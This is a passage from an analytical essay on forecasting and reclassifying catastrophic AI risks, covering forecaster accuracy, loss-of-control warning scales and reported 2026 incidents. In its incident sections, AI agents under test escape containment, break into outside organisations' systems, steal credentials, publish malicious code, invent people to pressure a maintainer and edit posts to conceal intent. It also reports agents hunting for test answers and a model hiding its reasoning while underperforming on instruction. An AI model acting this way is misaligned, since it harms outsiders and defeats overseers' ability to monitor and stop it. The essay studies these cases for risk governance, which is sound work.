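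In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

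Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate estimates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

The result is also uncertain because few people succeeded. In groups of about equal size, 6.6% and 5.2% are roughly five people and four. That is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the trial's own report says that it was underpowered. The novices did separate steps and never had to combine them into one complete procedure, which makes the trial easier than a real attempt. However, newer AI models built for biology make fewer errors when they plan experiments.

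*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training who used language models could perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. In a chain of probabilities, these opposite errors would partly cancel, so a forecaster could reach a reasonable total even though both estimates were wrong.

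After they learned the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave the estimates they would hold if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median of those estimates was 0.7%. A condition like this can also serve as a warning indicator, because researchers can repeat the trial and check whether it is met.

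### How good are the forecasters?

The best record of accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute later paired a worried group with a sceptical one in a project with 22 participants. The worried group ended with a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%.

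Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and specialists gave 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected facilities to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

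Overall, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat a formula that simply continued the current trend. Such a formula is hard to beat on things that change slowly or rarely happen, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to ask a group rather than one person.

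The most important finding for estimates of catastrophe is that people who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly. A good short-term record therefore doesn't help anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no record could settle the matter. They considered how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

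Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no such comparison group. Although nobody has ever seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, astronomers can estimate the risk because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to extinction, so estimates rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the judgements of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

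A forecaster might then point to a good record on other questions. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other also knows the true probabilities but never reports one below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million risk as one in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that the first forecaster is better.

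Detecting the difference between the two takes about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one forecast in 100. Their scores differ by an average of about 0.01 on those forecasts, and so by about 0.0001 over all forecasts. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a difference that small takes roughly 10,000², or 100 million, forecasts. Under another common rule, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

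The estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on someone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so a cautious forecaster rounds up.

The argument about tiny probabilities is convincing, but it covers less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and that people can usefully forecast AI milestones. Their thought experiment matters much less for larger probabilities. If the 18 risks that the Delphi panel put at 10% or more were independent, the chance of reaching 2030 without any of those catastrophes would be at most 15%. Five years without one would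 therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates, though weaker evidence because the risks overlap. A 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic is closer to the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,000 years without an epidemic to show that the rate was no higher.

Their advice to prefer the superforecasters' estimates is also outdated. In the scores published since then, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, with superforecasters less accurate on AI progress and more accurate on the laboratory trial.

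### Decisions imply a probability

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government deciding whether to fund a safeguard relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. Half of 0.1% of $1 trillion is $500 million, so a government that turns the safeguard down is acting as if the yearly chance were below 0.1%, and that unstated estimate can be just as wrong as a stated one.

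A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus adds, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that explicit probabilities make it possible to see who is consistently right about AI progress. A phrase like "a serious concern" is too vague to score for accuracy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about likelihood. If the uncertainty is as great as they claim, it should weaken that judgement too.

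The probability implied by a decision is not necessarily a good estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and it can't do that by saying that its decision implied a probability of 0.1%. Still, the reply shows that an official can start from the decision and ask how precise the estimate needs to be.

The forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 allow a rough test. Before the laboratory results came out, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The table applies the same calculation to three safeguards that would each halve the risk, using invented costs.

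| Yearly cost | Worth it if the yearly chance is above | Who would agree |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.004% | About three quarters of the forecasters or more |
| $500 million | 0.1% | Depends on whom you trust |
| $5 billion | 1% | About a quarter at most |

The cheap safeguard is worth buying under almost any of these estimates, but few of them justify the expensive one. The objection that the numbers are unreliable matters most in the middle row, where the decision depends on a probability that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that the policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible. The $20 million safeguard would fail that second condition because it has no benefit unless the risk is real.

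A company can treat its own waiting list in the same way. For the self-copying system, the entry might read "0.04% by the end of 2028, plausibly up to 9%; five-step chain, December 2026; main disagreement: whether a model would try". A reader who disagrees can change one step and see how much the estimate changes. If a control would be worth its cost at 0.01%, the company can adopt it without resolving the disagreement.

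## Reclassifying risks as evidence changes

An entry like this goes out of date as soon as the evidence about one of its five steps changes. If a model copied itself past ordinary security, the estimate for that step would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the overall estimate from about 0.04% to 0.12%. The company would have to notice the event before it could update the entry, which is easier if somebody has decided beforehand what to look for.

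Following a risk over time involves four decisions:

1. List the conditions for the harm that are missing today.
2. Choose an observable sign for each condition, and name the person who will look for it.
3. Fix in advance which results will move the risk up and which will move it down.
4. Set a review date, and list events that would bring it forward, such as the arrival of a much more capable model.

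People are often tempted to leave it vague which results would justify reclassifying a risk. A manager who sees an alarming test result a week before a launch can usually find a reason to call the test unrepresentative, and a worried colleague can just as easily find reasons to treat a glitch as the start of a disaster. Both will find this harder if they agreed on the criteria beforehand.

The table shows what an entry for severe loss of control might have looked like in June 2026. The wording and numbers are invented.

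| Missing condition | Sign | Moves the risk up | Moves the risk down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can get past the controls that contain it | Security alerts, containment tests | One escape that nobody arranged | Six months in which the newest models try and fail |
| It attacks outsiders' systems without anyone telling it to | Logs of tests and ordinary use | One confirmed case | No attempts in 10,000 difficult tasks |
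| People can't stop it after they notice | Time from discovery to shutdown | An agent that runs for a day despite efforts to stop it | Regular drills that end within an hour |

OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement has a leading indicator, which gives early warning, and a lagging indicator, which confirms what has already happened. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A leading indicator leaves more time to act but is more likely to be a false alarm.

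### Indicators and indications

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has published a method for tracking loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the method from intelligence services, which use it to warn of serious threats. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, troops massing at a border would be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of them there would be an indication.

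They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining access or data beyond set limits
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is not what people intended
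- model and behaviour drift, or gradually losing alignment during use

The indications then determine a warning level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to five levels but list six, presumably because they don't count Level 0, which is normal operation.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
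| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Unlike El Louadi's two levels, this scale can record partial progress towards a catastrophe. But it mainly measures how widely certain behaviours have spread, not how close anyone is to losing control. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared across experiments, academic research and production, which seems to rule out Level 1. They also wrote that there was no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. Both statements can be true, because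 a chatbot that deceives a customer is still easy to switch off.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running with reduced safeguards. Agents using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

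The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but the group carried on.

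The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

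The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

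Three different Claude models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
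- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic points out that the newest of the three models behaved best, but it also warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When others questioned its proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.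 AISI found no resulting harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Standard misuse safeguards off | Developers' cyber filters off |
| Known effects on outsiders | Stolen credentials, code and some private data | Stolen credentials and data; malicious code on 15 systems | Contact with real people, no harm found |
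| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | AISI, within about three days |

Anthropic and AISI both report the total number of runs, which most incident records lack, but their rates are very different. Claude broke into real systems in about one of every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed, while agents overstepped in about one of every 12 AISI runs. AISI's count includes failed attempts, and its agents had open internet access and a task that sometimes seemed impossible because of faulty instructions. Later AISI agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. A trigger such as "more than one attempt in 1,000 runs" is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the test conditions.

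AISI's overall rate also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. An entry should therefore name the models instead of referring to "AI agents" in general.

### Level 2, or something else?

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated all three sets of incidents Level 2 because they had moved from a test environment into production and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026).

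The incidents could be Level 1, because every agent was in a test with some safeguards off. If they count as production incidents, they could instead be Level 3, because there were several, at different organisations, and the think tank itself found a consistent pattern. In each case some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

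The incidents also fit parts of Level 4. One criterion is "three or more indicators in a single case", and the Institute for Security and Technology assigns three to AISI's most serious case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The agent's edits to its earlier posts look like strategic concealment. Hugging Face suffered measurable harm, though in a different incident. The rating should be Level 4 if one criterion is enough, but not if all four are necessary, because the incidents were not widespread. The published wording doesn't make clear how many are required.

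Level 2 is a reasonable compromise, but the incidents fit it poorly because the scale treats "laboratory" and "production" as alternatives. The agents were being tested in a laboratory when they broke into production servers, and the attack affected Hugging Face just as it would have outside a test. A better record would have separate fields for where the agent ran, whose systems it affected, and which safeguards were on.

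The same problem affects the definition of an observed risk, which requires a documented failure "in a system in real use". Read strictly, this could exclude a research model under test. It seems more sensible to count the incidents as observed, since they harmed real organisations, and to note the test conditions in the entry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler takes a similar view in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, arguing that two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

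That is true of one fairly narrow risk. Three entries would describe the position better:

- Agents under test, with safeguards reduced, break into outside organisations: observed, July 2026.
- A public AI product with its normal safeguards does the same on its own initiative: no documented case found. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their normal safeguards would have prevented their incidents, but each is vouching for its own product.
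- An AI system escapes and nobody can stop it: hypothetical, because people did stop these agents.

The first two conditions in the June entry for loss of control would now be met. Agents got past their controls, and they attacked outsiders without being told to. The remaining condition is that people can't stop an agent after they notice it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, which is reassuring. OpenAI's experience is less reassuring, because it rebuilt the system that the agents had been misusing in early July, and by 8 July they had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. This shows that a repair can fail within days, but it doesn't meet the remaining condition because OpenAI wasn't trying to shut the agents down at that point.

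### From "not yet capable" to Critical

Autonomous cyberattack ability moved faster, and OpenAI's own statements provide the dates.

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Even without safeguards, its best models can't yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | Releases the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | Can't rule out that a coming model, Astra, is Critical |
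| 1 September 2026 | Finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | Releases Astra with stronger safeguards |

A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this threshold "extremely high", but a model met it less than 17 months later.

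OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. These are strong results, although a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. But OpenAI's rules allow for an overall judgement, and it would have been odd to wait for more successful break-ins.

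The finding concerns what Astra can do. Astra was the first model to cross the Critical threshold, but it had caused no documented harm when OpenAI announced the finding. The documented harm, in the Hugging Face incident, involved two other models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and describes the other as similar in scale.

An entry for severe cyberattacks therefore needs separate lines for ability, access and harm. The ability has existed since at least September 2026. Access is harder to judge. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests with requests designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that get past the model still face further filters. Whether a determined attacker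 could get past every layer is best marked "not known". The line for harm should stay separate even if that changes, partly because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws.

### Changes of category without new evidence

A risk's classification can also change because a company redraws its categories. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a single risk, which it then split into three. Self-improvement remained a Tracked Category because it had its own threat model and tests. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough, although nobody had shown that autonomous replication had become less dangerous.

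The split was sensible because a model might speed up AI research without being able to keep itself running on rented computers, and a single grade for both abilities would be misleading. But a reader who compared the two versions of the framework might conclude that the danger of self-copying had fallen.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the same framework was more controversial. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons unconvincing. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. If a model could do that, society would struggle to respond even with advance notice. The post also argues that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI could answer that it still covers persuasion elsewhere, including as harmful manipulation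 in its Governance Framework of May 2026.

| Change at OpenAI | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement gets its own category | April 2025 | Separate threat model and tests |
| Autonomous replication moves to research | April 2025 | Threat model too immature |
| Persuasion leaves the framework | April 2025 | Did not fit the new criteria |
| Cybersecurity reaches High | February 2026 | More capable model |
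| Harmful manipulation enters a second framework | May 2026 | Legal requirements |
| Cybersecurity reaches Critical | September 2026 | More capable model |

Only the two cybersecurity changes happened because a model could do more. A change log should give the reason for each reclassification, so that readers don't mistake an editorial decision for evidence that the risk has grown or shrunk.

### Warnings that came too late

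OpenAI had signs of trouble about seven weeks before it understood what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and restarted its tests. The leaders who handled that incident did not know how significant the other team's observations in May were.

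OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff saw the signs, but apparently no rule linked an agent's unauthorised internet access to a decision to stop. Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

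AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A rule requiring a new review with every generation of models would probably have helped more than a fixed review date.

Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company only found it in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a lack of complaints from victims is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

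One of the missing conditions, a model persistent enough to use an existing way out, was also easy to overlook. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up. An analyst who looked only at successful escapes would have seen no change until agents first reached the internet in late May. Measuring how long agents kept trying might have given some warning.

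### Signs from training

Developers can look for signs even earlier, during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Such an increase could have been a leading indicator that an agent would attack systems without instructions.

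Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tests the link more directly. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause of the real incidents.

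The share of training tasks that reward cheating is therefore worth tracking. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put them back only after repairs. Outsiders can't see these figures unless a developer publishes them, so a company that buys a model would have to ask its supplier for them.

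### When to move a risk down

Rules for reclassifying risks should also cover evidence that a risk is lower. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the same exercise and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but a result of zero is stronger evidence when there are more tests. By the rule of three, finding no attempts in 100 independent tests would still be compatible with a rate of 3%.

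A more capable model can also make the signs less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to underperform in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. These tests instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found that Astra was otherwise less likely to break security rules. Even so, an entry that relies on reading a model's reasoning should have a second sign, such as network logs, before anyone uses the entry to move a risk down.

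### The cost of false alarms

Most alerts will be false because dangerous runs are rare, so a company that stopped work at every suspicious sign could avoid late triggers but would usually be stopping for a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs will produce about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 will be real.

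If a pause costs $100,000 and a missed break-in costs $5 million, a pause is worthwhile only when the chance that the alert is real is above 2%. Pausing for all 1,009 alerts would therefore cost more than it saved. If staff could quickly rule out two thirds of the false alarms, about 340 alerts would remain, and roughly 2.6% of them would be real. Pausing for each of those would be worth the money. (All these figures are invented.)

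OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind in August 2026. When its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Previously, a test could apparently continue unless somebody saw a good reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the staff who received the June alert would probably have had to show that it was harmless.

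The rule has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

Frequent false alarms can also cause late triggers, because people get used to dismissing alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. As a safeguard, a second person could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts each month. If several turn out to be real, the company should make alerts harder to dismiss.

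A developer can also act in stages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and the full finding followed 25 days later. If Astra had turned out to be only High, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on some projects. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

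### Thresholds rewritten as models reach them

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI was still preparing the update when Astra reached one, but it judged the model by the existing threshold rather than changing the threshold to avoid a Critical classification.

The weakness of the 2025 framework was that it set no standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI therefore had to decide what was adequate while a valuable product was waiting, and it released Astra two days after announcing the finding. The safeguards may well be adequate, and OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen them. But a standard written in 2025 would have been easier to trust, because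 nobody could have tailored it to Astra.

A company can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold. OpenAI's framework, mostly written in 2023, could hardly have covered groups of agents that share stolen passwords. But a company under commercial pressure can give the same reasons for a change that mainly suits its release schedule.

Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if the company rated each new model under both the old and the new wording and published both results. If the ratings agree, the change has not affected that model. If the new wording gives a lower rating, the company should apply the old safeguards to that model and use the new wording only starting with the next model.

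## Whether unobserved risks should receive less attention

Rules for moving a risk up or down don't settle how much money and attention it should get while nobody has seen it cause harm. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote of the largest risks, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disagrees with it.

### Why observed harms might come first

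An observed harm has known victims, a testable remedy, and usually somebody to hold responsible. When lawyers cite invented cases, a judge can fine them, a software firm can add a tool that looks up real cases, and a year later Charlotin's count of such filings gives a rough idea of whether these measures helped. Nobody can check in the same way whether a safeguard has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, because the most likely outcome with or without it is a century without a catastrophe.

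El Louadi, whose table separates observable risks from speculative ones, argues that attention to the speculative risks makes the observable ones worse. Money and political effort go into rules for machines that nobody has built or can study. The biggest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and so escape antitrust and privacy law. The public tolerates present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

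The point about big firms is the most plausible of these, since a rule that only a company with a large safety department can meet also keeps out its competitors. But El Louadi relies mostly on the opinions of two other industry critics, Shoshana Zuboff and Meredith Whittaker. El Louadi's only figure for misallocation is annual spending on AI research and development, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Companies spend that money on building AI, so the rise is no evidence that work on catastrophes takes funds from anything else.

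El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good described in 1965, should make people sceptical that one is near. But for most of those years no computer could have redesigned itself, so they are weak evidence about whether one is near. The decades before ChatGPT were similarly weak evidence that lawyers would never file material a chatbot had made up. El Louadi concedes that the article's data don't rule out a later acceleration.

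Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that anyone can put a useful number on the chance of extinction. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved whether it was on course. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, because its likelihood depends on how events unfold and more observation would probably not settle it.

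In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous damage while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, which come from people using AI for their own ends.

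Narayanan and Kapoor's most persuasive argument is that precautions against speculative risks can increase the risks they consider more important. A government that fears superintelligence may want only a few companies to have powerful AI, because a few are easier to watch. Such a restriction would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would affect them all.

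### Is "speculative" a useful category?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start improving itself within about two to ten years, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between asteroids and wars. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Somebody who knew the whole future would put the chance of either a war or an asteroid strike at 0% or 100%. The group also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

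Its main example is the coronavirus in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others objected that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. Waiting for proof would have used up the time to prepare. One example can't show how often such warnings come true, and the group itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It claims only that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

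The boundary is blurred, as the reply argues, but the asteroid example also suggests how to handle a speculative risk. Astronomers took more measurements of YR4, which were cheap compared with an impact, rather than ignoring it or evacuating anyone. If research could show that a risk is zero, that is a good reason to fund the research, and Narayanan and Kapoor do call for more of it.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to weaken the argument about minor jobs, because it mostly involved an unreleased model that had no customers whose caution could have stopped it. But OpenAI did tighten its controls afterwards, which is roughly what one would expect from the story of the thieving robot.

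### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a useless or even harmful rule, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people unprotected.

Early action has gone wrong before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. It imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

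*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the danger of waiting with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the logic behind the rule of three, nine safe flights could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of disaster as high as 28% on every flight.

AI systems are also hard to study because they keep changing. Anthropic (2026) reports that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

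Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but the subtler prejudice that remains in its word associations after training is harder to detect. Because most AI research comes from a handful of countries, researchers are more likely to look for discrimination by race or gender than by caste.

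A government that demands strong evidence before it acts will neglect some people whom AI is already hurting, such as those facing subtle prejudice or caste discrimination, as well as people it might hurt later. Anyone who wants to put present victims first therefore has as much reason to worry about that demand as someone who fears a catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should wait for "reasonably positive evidence". But smokers were already dying by then, so the industry was disputing an observed harm. The ozone layer is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

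By the time anyone observes an irreversible harm, it is too late to prevent or undo it, so a policy of waiting for the harm itself can't work. But people may be able to observe earlier steps toward it, such as an agent escaping from a test or a novice growing a virus in a laboratory. Waiting for this kind of evidence can work if the remaining steps take longer than the response.

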